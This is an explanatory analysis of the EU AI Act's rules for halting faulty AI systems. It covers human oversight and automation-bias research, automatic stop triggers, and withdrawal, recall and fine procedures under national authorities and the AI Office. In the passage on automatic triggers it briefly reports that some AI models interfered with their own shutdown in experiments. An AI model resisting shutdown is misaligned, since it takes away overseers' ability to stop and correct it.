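Suppose a bank uses a credit-scoring system that makes 1,200 decisions an hour. At 9 a.m., a faulty update starts lowering the scores of applicants from certain postcodes. An employee notices at noon, and stopping the system takes another five minutes.

The system made 3,600 decisions in three hours and another 100 in the five minutes it took to halt, so the bank has to review 3,700. The stop keeps that number from growing, but it reverses none of the decisions already made. It doesn't help someone who has already lost a flat because the bank refused them a loan at ten o'clock.

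Most of the damage comes from the delay in noticing the problem. Noticing it twice as fast would spare the bank 1,800 reviews, compared with 50 for halting the system twice as fast. At ten minutes a file, one person would need more than fifteen working weeks to complete the whole review.

The review also depends on the logs, which have to record which version of the system scored each applicant and on what data. If the bank can't establish that the fault began at nine, it has to start the review from the last time it knows the system worked.

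Meanwhile, the bank must suspend the system and notify the provider and the authority. If the postcodes stand in for ethnic origin, this is probably also a serious incident. The European Commission's draft lists almost exactly this case, systematic loan refusals in mostly minority neighbourhoods, as one that must still be reported under the AI Act, even though financial firms report other failures elsewhere. The bank would have 24 hours to tell the provider, and the provider would have at most 15 days to report. If the provider sent the same update to twenty other banks, it must also deal with their systems under Article 20.

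The duties in Articles 20 and 26 concern the system, and neither article expressly requires anyone to reopen the 3,700 decisions. Applicants may still have claims under discrimination or data protection law. The bank would be wise to plan a review of those decisions, including staffing, before it needs one.

### Do people intervene well?

Article 14 relies on overseers to notice anomalies in a system's output, and *Better together*, a legal article on oversight and fairness, points out that these may include unfair results. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany to test whether professionals notice such anomalies (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

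The researchers had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans. The "fair" models used neither. Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with advice from the generic AI, the fair AI or no AI. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Each professional's pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed.

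The warning made no measurable difference to how far people relied on the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues reported in a conference abstract that the professionals followed its advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased, which is not much more than the 50% that tossing a coin would produce. Even this weak influence changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. Bias by nationality persisted even with the fair AI.

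The researchers concluded that participants had shown algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias, the tendency to trust it too readily. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, including the discriminatory one. The payment scheme therefore rewarded discrimination, which made the experiment a difficult test of oversight but not an unrealistic one, since employers also pay for results.

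The follow-up interviews with 13 of the participants are more directly relevant to stopping. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and said they seldom learned whether a decision had been right. People like this may well hesitate to use a stop button, but the experiment didn't test this because it didn't include one.

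Choosing between two applicants also keeps a person busy, whereas many overseers mostly watch. In 2018 a self-driving test car in the United States killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* recounts that the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for its operator to stop paying attention, and that it alerted her only 0.2 seconds before the collision. No stop function could have helped by then. One accident is little evidence of how often overseers fail, but it shows how they can fail when a system works well for long enough that they stop watching and then have to act immediately.

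Automation bias has long been documented in aviation and medicine. Its known causes include tiredness, workload, poor training, screen design and whether the person is accountable for the outcome. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that attempts to correct it can go too far and make people discount sound advice. An overseer who trusts the system too much stops it too late, while one who distrusts it keeps stopping it when it is working properly, until management removes the overseer's power to do so.

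### Criticism of Article 14, and the replies

Laux and Ruschemeier, two legal scholars, object that the Act puts the duty to address automation bias on the wrong company. Article 14 obliges the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but the deployer decides their hours, their caseload and whether they are punished for slowing things down. A provider could also treat a line in the manual, warning that people tend to trust machines, as enough to meet the duty. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act requires measures that work, because Article 14 says oversight must be effective. They also argue that Article 26 should be read as giving deployers a share of the duty.

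Enforcement would still be difficult. A single missed fault rarely proves automation bias, since the overseer may have made an ordinary mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the working conditions and the time stamps in the logs. For example, time stamps showing 400 files approved in ten minutes would suggest that the overseer was not reading them.

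It may also be unclear whether there was a fault. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from the psychologist Markus Langer and colleagues. The provider of a hiring system promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the most successful group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system invites four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise, but inviting one more woman would have kept it. Some overseers would halt the system and others would let it run. EU discrimination law doesn't settle the question, because it has relied less on fixed statistics than on context.

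Ben Green goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which Laux and Ruschemeier cite. He argues that people can't perform the oversight such policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to flawed algorithms. A public body can point to the person in charge and avoid the question of whether it should use the algorithm at all. Green wrote about governments, before the Act was final, but a bank could use its overseer the same way.

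Training is the usual remedy, and Article 26 already requires it, but it helps only if it gives people practice with real failures. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a plain warning about discrimination had no visible effect. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) adds that overseers need a system transparent enough to check. Laux and Ruschemeier want the harmonised standards to refer to current research on automation bias, so that providers can't choose whatever is cheapest.

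Authority to act costs less than training and probably matters more for the stop function. The interviews suggest that many overseers will put their employer's interests first when these conflict with their own judgement. An employer can change what overseers understand its interests to be by stating in writing that nobody will be penalised for a halt made in good faith, even if it proves to be a false alarm, and then keeping to that the first time a halt costs money. McClune (2026) likewise argues in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you* that the human overseer needs a real job.

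Green proposes moving the check from the individual to the institution. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the kind of oversight it proposes, and the public would then review its case. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Laux similarly proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will fail, for instance by making them justify their decisions and having several people decide together. Group decisions are too slow for an emergency stop, though they suit a review of a system's results over a month.

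Article 27 of the Act requires some deployers to describe their oversight in an assessment in advance and send the results to the authority, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to test whether the overseers notice faults. The Parliament Magazine called for mandatory tests while the Act was still a proposal. A deployer can run one voluntarily by showing a known fault on the system's screen during a normal shift and timing how long someone takes to press the stop button.

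Automatic triggers address the delay most directly. The bank's system makes a decision every three seconds, too fast for an employee to check each one. Software that compares rejection rates by postcode could halt the system after ten minutes, when it had made 200 decisions instead of 3,700. Like the stop function, the trigger should run outside the system, partly because some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown in experiments. But a trigger can only catch faults that somebody thought to measure. Somebody also has to set the threshold, and if it is too strict, the system halts so often that staff learn to restart it without checking for a fault.

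## How a national authority orders a withdrawal or recall

A deployer can switch off only its own copy of a faulty system, and a provider may dispute the fault or take months to repair it. Article 79 lets a national market surveillance authority overrule them both by evaluating the system and, if it finds a breach of the Act, ordering a company to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company does too little, the authority imposes its own measures, which the other member states must eventually match unless someone objects.

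The authority can address the order to any "operator", the Act's term for providers, deployers, importers, distributors, authorised representatives and product manufacturers. If a provider outside the Union ignores the authority, the authority can order the provider's European reseller to act.

### Which authority is responsible

Which authority is responsible depends mainly on what the system is for, according to the European Commission's *Article 74* page. A bank's credit-scoring system normally falls to the national financial supervisor, but its CV-sorting program doesn't, because hiring isn't directly connected with the bank's financial services. High-risk systems for policing, border control and the courts fall to the data protection authority or an equally independent body.

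The authority that already supervises a product covered by Section A of Annex I, such as a surgical robot, also supervises the AI in it. That authority follows the procedure in the product law instead of Articles 79 to 83, provided that procedure protects people equally well. For most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, the AI Office replaces the national authority.

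### Suspicion and evaluation

An authority must evaluate a system when it has "sufficient reason to consider" that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act takes its definition of risk from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. A product presents a risk if it could do harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable in its intended or foreseeable use. A hiring program that rejects everyone over fifty should meet this definition, but one that only turns down some good applicants, as every hiring program will, probably does not.

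The authority's suspicion may come from an incident report, a deployer that has suspended the system, or its own checks. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can also complain under Article 85, even if the system never affected them. The article, as reproduced on Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* page, requires the authority to take complaints into account but doesn't guarantee the complainant a ruling.

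The evaluation covers all the Act's requirements, so a complaint about age discrimination can lead to an order about a missing stop function. Regulation 2019/1020 (EUR-Lex, 2024) allows authorities to demand documents, inspect premises unannounced, obtain samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. Article 74 of the AI Act lets them inspect and sample remotely. For example, an official could open an account with a CV-sorting service under another name and try the stop button.

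Providers of high-risk systems must also give the authority full access to the documentation and training data it needs for its task. The authority can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and has either exhausted tests based on the data and documentation or found those tests insufficient.

Where fundamental rights are at risk, the authority must inform and cooperate with the public bodies that protect those rights, such as equality bodies. If the documents don't show whether a high-risk system has infringed someone's rights, these bodies can ask the authority to organise technical tests.

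Article 79 sets no deadline for the evaluation. Its time limits begin only after the authority has made a finding, so a slow evaluation could take longer than all the later steps combined.

### The hearing and the order

Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020 gives the operator a right to be heard. Before issuing an order, the authority must normally give the operator at least ten working days to comment. The order must state its exact grounds, and the authority must tell the operator how and by when it can challenge the order under national law.

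Once the authority has found a breach, it must "without undue delay" require the operator to bring the system into compliance, withdraw it or recall it. The authority sets a period of up to 15 working days, or less if the relevant product law has a shorter limit. Article 79 doesn't specify when the period begins, but it presumably runs from the order, since an operator can't comply before receiving it. Including the hearing that precedes the order, an ordinary case takes at least five weeks from the authority's draft findings to the end of the longest permitted period.

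Three weeks may be enough to add a halt control to a recruiter's screen, but it is unlikely to be enough to build the fallback controller that a grid-balancing system needs to stop safely. The grid system's provider would probably have to withdraw it until the fallback was ready. Authorities must use their powers proportionately, and recalling a controller that grid operators already depend on is a much bigger step than ending new sales.

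The operator must take corrective action for every affected system it has made available in the Union, so a provider that receives an order from an Italian authority must also correct the copies it has supplied in other member states.

### If the operator does too little

If the operator doesn't take adequate action before the period ends, Article 79(5) requires the authority to take provisional measures to prohibit or restrict the system on its national market, withdraw it or recall it. These measures bind the operator at once and need no prior approval, although the Commission may later find them unjustified.

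The authority must notify the Commission and the other member states without undue delay. The notification describes the system, its origin and supply chain, the alleged breach, the risk, the measures and the operator's arguments. It must also indicate whether any of four causes applies, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 79* page lists:

- a prohibited practice
- a high-risk system's failure to meet its requirements
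- a shortcoming in a harmonised standard or in the Commission's common specifications
- a breach of the transparency rules

A system without a stop function would normally fail to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. If the provider built the function to a harmonised standard and it still didn't work, the fault may be in the standard.

The other authorities and the Commission then have three months from receiving the notification to object. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must take appropriate restrictive measures on their own markets. The period is 30 days for practices prohibited under Article 5. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 79* page gives the shorter period for "serious non-compliance", but the article itself applies it only to breaches of Article 5, so the three-month period would still apply to a dangerous grid controller.

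During those months the system may remain on sale in other countries, unless their authorities act on their own. The provider must already correct it everywhere, but a provider that has defied one authority might not do so voluntarily.

### The Commission's review under Article 81

If another state's authority objects in time, or if the Commission considers the measure contrary to EU law, the Commission must consult the national authority and the operator and evaluate the measure. It has six months to decide, or 60 days for a prohibited practice. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, a law firm's copy of the enforcement rules, shows that both periods run from the original notification, not from the objection. An objection on the last permitted day leaves the Commission three of the six months.

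If the Commission approves the national measure, all member states must take appropriate restrictive measures against the system. If the Commission rejects it, the national authority must withdraw the measure. Article 81 doesn't specify what happens if the Commission misses its deadline. The national measure presumably stays in force until the Commission or a court ends it.

The operator can't start this review itself. It has to use the remedies available under national law, or hope that another state objects.

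When the Commission approves a national measure and attributes the system's non-compliance to a faulty harmonised standard, it must also start the EU procedure for challenging that standard. Many providers will probably build their stop functions to the human oversight standard once it is finished, so a fault in that standard could affect all of them.

### What Regulation 2019/1020 adds

The AI Act applies the whole of Regulation 2019/1020 to AI systems, so authorities have more options than Article 79 names. Article 16 of the regulation lists actions they can require of a company. Besides withdrawal and recall, these include warning users, attaching conditions to future sales and "destroying the product or otherwise rendering it inoperable". Rendering software inoperable could mean revoking licence keys or shutting down the servers it runs on.

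An authority may require warnings or conditions on sale only where the product's danger is limited to certain circumstances or certain users. If a CV-sorting system discriminates wherever employers use it, a warning label is not a lawful substitute for fixing it.

Article 16 also covers products that fail to conform, even without proof of risk. An authority that can show that a stop function is missing, but not that this endangers anyone, could use Article 16 instead of Article 79. Under Article 16, the authority sets the deadline, with no 15-day maximum. A provider might reply that Article 79 displaces Article 16 because it is more specific, but that argument is weaker when Article 79 doesn't apply because there is no risk.

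Under Article 14(4)(k), authorities can also act against websites and other online interfaces, but only when a product presents a serious risk and there is no other effective way to eliminate it. The authority must first require the removal of content about the product or a warning to users. It can require internet companies to restrict access to the site only if this request fails. If people use a system through a website, blocking the site would also block the system for most of its users in that country.

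National law determines how authorities exercise these powers. A member state may let its authority act directly, or require it to act through another public body or apply to a court. The same order can therefore take longer in one country than in another. Member states may allow their authorities to charge the operator for the full cost of the case, including testing.

If the provider is based in another member state, the authority can ask its counterpart there to enforce the rules. The counterpart must act without delay, but it may refuse if the request lacks information, conflicts with EU product law or would substantially impair its own work. An understaffed authority could easily give the last reason.

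### A calendar for a missing stop function

Suppose a provider first sells a CV-sorting program in mid-December 2027, after the high-risk requirements begin to apply to such systems. In early January, a rejected applicant complains that the program turns down everyone over fifty. The authority's tests support the complaint and also show that recruiters cannot halt the program.

| Date in 2028 | Step | Basis |
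|---|---|---|
| Friday 21 January | The authority sends the provider its draft findings | Article 18, Regulation 2019/1020 |
| Friday 4 February | The provider's ten working days for comments end | Article 18, Regulation 2019/1020 |
| Monday 7 February | The authority finds a breach of Article 14 and orders correction | Article 79(2) |
| Monday 28 February | The 15 working days end without a repair | Article 79(2) |
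| Wednesday 1 March | The authority bans sales, orders a recall on its market and notifies the Commission and other states | Article 79(5) |
| Thursday 1 June | Last day for objections; without one, the measure counts as justified | Article 79(8) |
| Friday 1 September | Latest date for a Commission decision if someone has objected | Article 81(1) |

The table assumes that no public holidays fall within the periods counted in working days and that everyone receives the notification on the day the authority sends it.

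Article 18 applies to every measure, so the authority appears to need a hearing before the ban of 1 March as well as before the order of 7 February. The authority would be wise to invite comments on a possible ban during the 15 working days. If it waited until they ended, the ten working days for comments would last until 13 March, and the ban could start on 14 March at the earliest.

The deadlines after notification are much shorter for a prohibited system, such as an app for making fake nude pictures of real people without their consent. With the same notification on 1 March, objections would be due by 31 March and the Commission would have until 30 April to decide.

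### What an authority can do in an emergency

The 15 working days are a maximum, so an authority can give the operator a single day. It can also skip the prior hearing if the matter is too urgent to wait for one, but it must hear the operator as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review its action. An authority that used both options could find a breach in the morning and require the system to be offline by the next day.

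Article 79 doesn't provide for an interim order while an evaluation is under way. Article 19 of Regulation 2019/1020 partly fills this gap. Authorities must ensure that a product presenting a serious risk is withdrawn or recalled, if no other effective means would eliminate the risk, or that its sale is prohibited. A risk is serious when the likelihood and severity of the harm require rapid intervention. The authority must show this with a risk assessment, and can't treat a system as a serious risk merely because a competitor sells a safer one. If the reasons for the measure or its effects extend beyond one country, the authority must immediately notify the Commission through RAPEX, the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products.

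Under Article 73(8) of the AI Act, an authority that receives a report of a serious incident must take the appropriate measures provided for in Article 19 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 within seven days. If a provider reported a death on Monday 7 February 2028, the authority would have to act by 14 February. An ordinary hearing that began the day after the report would last until 21 February, so the authority would have to rely on the exception for urgent cases to order a recall in time.

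Article 19 may also cover dangerous systems that break none of the Act's rules, because it depends on risk rather than a breach. The recitals are hard to reconcile on this point. Recital 156 allows measures against "all AI systems when they present a risk", even though most have no specific requirements to meet, while recital 157 keeps the Article 79 procedure for high-risk, prohibited and insufficiently transparent systems. An Article 79 order requires a finding of non-compliance, so Article 19 looks like the better basis for acting against a dangerous but compliant system. Until the high-risk requirements apply, Article 19 may be the only way under these rules to recall a dangerous high-risk system that doesn't breach the prohibitions or the transparency rules.

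### Misclassified, compliant and badly documented systems

Article 6(3) exempts some systems in the areas listed in Annex III from high-risk classification, for example those that perform only a narrow procedural task. Providers decide for themselves whether their system qualifies, so a provider could claim the exemption to avoid building a stop function. Under Article 80, an authority that has sufficient reason to doubt the classification can examine it without having to show that the system is dangerous.

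If the system turns out to be high-risk, the authority must order the provider to comply within a period the authority may set. Article 80 does not limit this period to 15 days. A provider that fails to comply faces fines and the same provisional measures as under Article 79. The provider is also liable to a fine if the authority establishes that it misclassified the system to avoid the requirements.

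Authorities can look for suspicious cases in the EU database, where providers must register systems that they have exempted. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made this harder by removing two items from the entry, the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of member states where the system is on sale. The entry must still name the exemption the provider relies on, but an official who wants to know why it should apply will have to ask the provider.

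Article 82 covers high-risk systems that are dangerous even though they comply with the Act. Article 20 doesn't clearly oblige providers to correct or recall such systems. After consulting the relevant body for fundamental rights, the authority must require the operator to remove the risk without undue delay. It must then immediately inform the Commission and the other member states, and the Commission decides whether the measure is justified. The Commission has no fixed deadline, and silence doesn't count as approval under this article.

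Paperwork failures fall under Article 83. The European Commission's *Article 83* page lists them: a missing or wrongly used CE marking (the manufacturer's sign that a product meets EU rules), a missing or incorrect declaration of conformity, no registration in the EU database, no authorised representative where the Act requires one, and no available technical documentation. The authority must first tell the provider to correct the failure. If the failure persists, the authority must take proportionate measures, which can go as far as a recall. Recalling an otherwise sound AI system over a missing CE marking would rarely be proportionate. Missing technical documentation is more serious, because without it an authority may be unable to tell how the stop function is supposed to work.

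### Fines

An authority can order a system's withdrawal to stop the risk and also impose a fine to punish the breach. Article 99 sets three ceilings for fines, each with a fixed amount and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). Since the Omnibus, the lower figure also applies to small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown the SME category, except when they breach a prohibition.

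| Breach | Ceiling | Large company, €2 billion turnover | Small mid-cap, €100 million | SME, €10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | €140 million | €35 million | €700,000 |
| Operators' duties, including a missing stop function | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | €3 million | €300,000 |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million | €1 million | €100,000 |

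The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is more than a third of yearly turnover for the small mid-cap in this table. The actual fine may be lower, depending on how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, whether it was intentional and whether the company cooperated. A provider that withdraws its system quickly can therefore expect a smaller fine.

Article 99 doesn't list disobeying an Article 79 order among the breaches that have their own maximum fine. Member states must set penalties for any infringement of the Act by operators, so the penalty for disobeying an order depends partly on national law. Member states also decide how far their own public bodies can be fined.

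### How many authorities are ready

Each EU member state designates a single point of contact to deal with the public and with other authorities. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that in March 2026, seven months after the deadline for designating authorities, the Commission's list of these contacts had entries for only eight of the 27 states. The Commission's page *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marked three of those entries, for Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as awaiting final adoption at national level.

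The Commission's list lagged somewhat behind national law. On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine states that had designated both a market surveillance authority and the authority that approves outside assessors. They included Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, which were missing from the Commission's list. Another twelve had draft laws, announcements or one of the two authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had neither.

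Germany has since joined the first group. Its implementing law took effect on 29 July and gives the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecoms and energy networks, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026). That makes at least ten states by late 2026, and probably more, because other bills were well advanced. Poland's lower house, for instance, had passed its bill in June.

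*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), a database published on 1 September, records 41 market surveillance authorities across the 27 member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and lists Bulgaria among the undefined cases. One country can have many authorities, as in Ireland, which has given the role to 15 existing bodies, so the total doesn't measure how many states are ready.

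A designated authority may also be ineffective. The Act requires authorities to have adequate staff and money and to work independently. Hungary designated its Minister for Enterprise Development, who may find it hard to order a promising Hungarian company to recall its product.

When a country has no market surveillance authority, the procedure is weaker for every other country. Nobody there can examine a measure notified by another state, yet the lack of an objection still counts towards approving it. Nobody there can enforce the resulting restrictions either, so the system stays on sale in that country. All 27 states have named their fundamental-rights bodies, but under the Omnibus those bodies obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, so without one they have nobody to request them from. The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against states that fail to designate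 an authority.

EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that enforcement began in August, but no national authority appears to have publicly ordered a withdrawal or recall under Article 79 by early December. An order that an operator quietly obeyed might go unreported, but Regulation 2019/1020 requires that the public be informed when an authority has to impose a withdrawal or recall itself.

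The best-known enforcement activity so far has been at EU level. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November, which is not the same as issuing an order. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a New York Times finding that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement of the Act. The first national order may well concern an app that makes fake nude pictures, since the ban on such apps now applies and an authority can often gather the evidence by trying the app.

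## When the AI Office is the authority

The Digital Omnibus made the AI Office solely responsible for two groups of AI systems. The first is same-provider systems, such as an assistant sold by the company that trained its model. The second is systems that are, or are built into, very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission designates these platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act (DSA) when at least 45 million people in the Union use them each month. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) lists Facebook, YouTube and Google Search as examples.

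The 2024 version of Article 75 let the AI Office supervise a system if one company had developed both the system and its model. The Omnibus extended this power to systems whose model was developed by another company in the same corporate group, and to the platforms and search engines. It also excluded the national authorities from this supervision.

### Which systems national authorities keep

The European Commission's *Article 75* page lists four kinds of same-provider system that stay with national authorities:

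- systems related to products covered by Annex I, such as surgical robots
- systems for critical infrastructure (Annex III, point 2)
- systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)"
- systems for the administration of justice (Annex III, point 8)

A national authority therefore supervises a grid-balancing system sold by a model developer. According to a recital in the EU's amending regulation, national authorities should stay responsible in certain cases, particularly where a sector has its own supervision. The third exception is badly drafted, because it refers to Article 74(6), which is about financial institutions and makes little sense for the police. The legislators presumably meant this reference to limit only the exception for financial institutions.

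None of the four exceptions applies to systems built into the large platforms and search engines.

The AI Office has exclusive competence over the provider, and over deployers only if they are the provider or belong to its group. If a model developer sells a CV-sorting program, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the employers who use the program. If a start-up builds a similar program on another company's model, the national authority supervises both the start-up and the employers. If an authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply what the Office considers relevant within 30 days.

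Providers of high-risk systems supervised by the AI Office must report serious incidents to it instead of to a national authority. The AI Office then informs the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an American company has its representative in Ireland and its system harms someone in Portugal, Article 75 requires the AI Office to tell the Irish authority but doesn't mention the Portuguese one.

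### From suspicion to decision

The AI Office may open an investigation when it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" that a provider or deployer has breached the Act, whereas a national authority starts from a risk. The Office can act on its own initiative or on a complaint. The Commission has set up an online complaint tool for suspected breaches in the AI Office's exclusive area and a separate confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news service Yicai.

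The AI Office can gather evidence before it formally opens an investigation. The *Article 75a* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets out two kinds of information request. A company may ignore a "simple request", but a false or misleading answer can lead to a fine. A request made by decision is binding, and the company can challenge it before the Court of Justice of the European Union. The AI Office can also order a company to give it access to a system, explain how the system works and keep all relevant data. After a dangerous malfunction, it should send the order to keep data first, because a hurried repair may overwrite the logs.

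During an inspection, officials may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but may not review whether it is necessary. Officials may enter only premises in the Union, and many model developers have their engineers and servers elsewhere, so remote inspections and access orders will often be more useful.

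Before deciding that a company has breached the Act, the AI Office must send it preliminary findings and explain which measures it is considering. The company also has the right to a hearing under Regulation 2019/1020. Before requiring any measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" in which the company can offer commitments. For example, the provider of a chatbot that doesn't tell users they are talking to a machine might promise to add a notice within two weeks.

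Article 75b lets the AI Office make a company's commitments binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitments, or the decision rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. Commitments can fix a problem sooner than a contested decision would. They work poorly for a system that is doing harm now, unless the company halts it during the talks.

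If the case continues and the AI Office finds a breach, it must adopt a non-compliance decision. Where relevant, the decision orders the company to comply within a reasonable period, and the company must report what it has done. If the AI Office finds no grounds for such a decision, it must close the case.

Before banning, restricting, withdrawing or recalling a system on a national market, the AI Office must notify that country's market surveillance authority. Article 75(1d) doesn't set a waiting period or give the national authority a veto.

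| | National authority | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for starting | Sufficient reason to consider that the system presents a risk | Reasonable grounds to suspect a breach |
| Must it start? | Yes, it must evaluate the system | No, it may open an investigation |
| Time for the company to comply | At most 15 working days under Article 79 | A "reasonable period" under Article 75c |
| Role of other authorities | They can object within three months | They receive notice in advance |
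| Fine for disobeying an order | Depends partly on national law | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company |

### What the AI Office can order

Article 75a gives the AI Office the powers that national authorities have under the enforcement section of the AI Act, which includes Article 79, as well as the powers in Articles 14(4) and 16(3) of Regulation 2019/1020. The AI Office can therefore order the same measures as a national authority, such as warning users, recalling a system or making it inoperable. In the most serious cases, it can also have a website blocked.

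Suppose a model developer's AI assistant includes an image tool that readily makes fake nude pictures of real people. Since 2 December 2026 it has been illegal to place such a system on the market without reasonable safeguards. The AI Office could order the provider to disable only the image tool. If the provider refused, the AI Office could ban the whole assistant until the safeguards worked. For an AI agent that carries out tasks by itself, the AI Office could limit further sales to a version that can't make payments.

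Article 93, which covers general-purpose models, mentions restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model, but not warning users, making a system inoperable or blocking a website. It describes the Commission as "requesting" these measures. The AI Office can often act on a developer's own chatbot or agent under the more precise rules for systems and leave the model available to other companies.

The AI Office still needs a legal ground for using these measures. Regulation 2019/1020 allows them when a product breaches the rules or is liable to endanger its users' health or safety. Most chatbots and agents are not high-risk systems, and those that are have no high-risk requirements to meet before December 2027. An agent that deletes a customer's files by mistake may breach none of the rules now in force and endanger nobody's health, in which case the AI Office would probably have no ground for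 using the measures.

### Requests from national authorities, and emergencies

A national authority that suspects a breach involving a system the AI Office supervises can send the AI Office a reasoned request under Article 75(2a), but can't order the provider to withdraw the system. The request must name the provider or deployer and the requesting authority, describe the facts, identify the rules allegedly broken and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for the suspicion. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and answer without undue delay, within four months at most.

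In answering an authority's request, the AI Office only has to say whether it intends to use its powers and, if not, why. If the authority sends the request on 11 January 2027, the AI Office can take until 11 May to reply that it will look into the matter, and the investigation that follows has no deadline. In an urgent case under Article 79, a national authority could have a system offline the day after finding a breach.

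The request also has to go through the country's single point of contact, which many countries were late to designate. Article 75a provides a less formal route: an authority with "reason to suspect" a breach may ask the AI Office to assess the matter. It doesn't list what the request must contain, but it also sets no deadline for an answer. In an emergency, an authority would be wise to use both routes and to telephone as well.

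Four months is clearly too slow for an emergency, but the AI Office doesn't have to take four months, or wait for a request at all. How quickly it can stop a system depends on which power it uses. A non-compliance decision requires preliminary findings first, and Article 75c has no exception for urgent cases. Nor do Articles 75a to 75d provide for interim measures. (The DSA does, which may help if a dangerous system is part of a large platform and the platform also appears to be breaching the DSA.)

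An order under Article 16(3) of Regulation 2019/1020 would be faster, because the AI Office can postpone the company's hearing in an urgent case. Recital 33 of the amending regulation gives the Article 16(3) measures as an example of powers the AI Office may rely on, so an order within a few days looks lawful, provided that the AI Office first notifies the national authorities concerned. A provider might still object that such an order evades the safeguards of Article 75c, because the same recital forbids the AI Office to get round the limits on one power by using a related one.

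Once the high-risk rules apply, an authority must act within seven days of receiving a serious incident report about a high-risk system. The same rule applies, with the necessary changes, to reports sent to the AI Office.

The AI Office may not have enough staff to act this quickly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the staff of its evaluation unit at 36. In *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to member states, the European Commission estimated that supervising the additional systems would take another 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom could come from existing teams. The final law requires that the AI Office receive adequate resources but leaves the amount to the budget procedure.

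If the AI Office is slow or declines to act, a national authority can still restrict some local use, because it supervises deployers outside the provider's group. For example, it could order a recruitment agency to stop using a model developer's CV-sorting program. That would not help people who use a chatbot at home. It is unclear whether the authority could also order an independent reseller to stop selling the program, because Article 75 gives the AI Office exclusive competence over providers and some deployers but doesn't mention distributors.

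### Fines and daily payments for a company with €10 billion in turnover

The AI Office can impose fines itself, up to the same maximums as national authorities. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum for most breaches is 3% of turnover, or €300 million. *Article 75c* applies this maximum to disobeying an order, breaking a binding commitment, and any breach of the Act that has no maximum of its own. The same company could be fined up to 7%, or €700 million, for a prohibited practice, and up to 1%, or €100 million, for giving incorrect or misleading information.

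The AI Office can also impose periodic penalty payments, which accumulate for each day that a company fails to do what a decision requires. They can enforce an information request made by decision, an inspection, a binding commitment, a non-compliance decision or a corrective measure such as a recall. The maximum is 5% of average daily turnover:

€10 billion ÷ 365 = about €27.4 million a day

5% of €27.4 million = about €1.37 million a day

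The cap is clumsily worded as 5% of "the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" for the previous financial year, counted per day. This could mean 5% of a whole year's turnover for every day of delay, or €500 million a day for this company. The legislators can hardly have meant that, and it would be difficult to reconcile with the requirement that the payments be proportionate.

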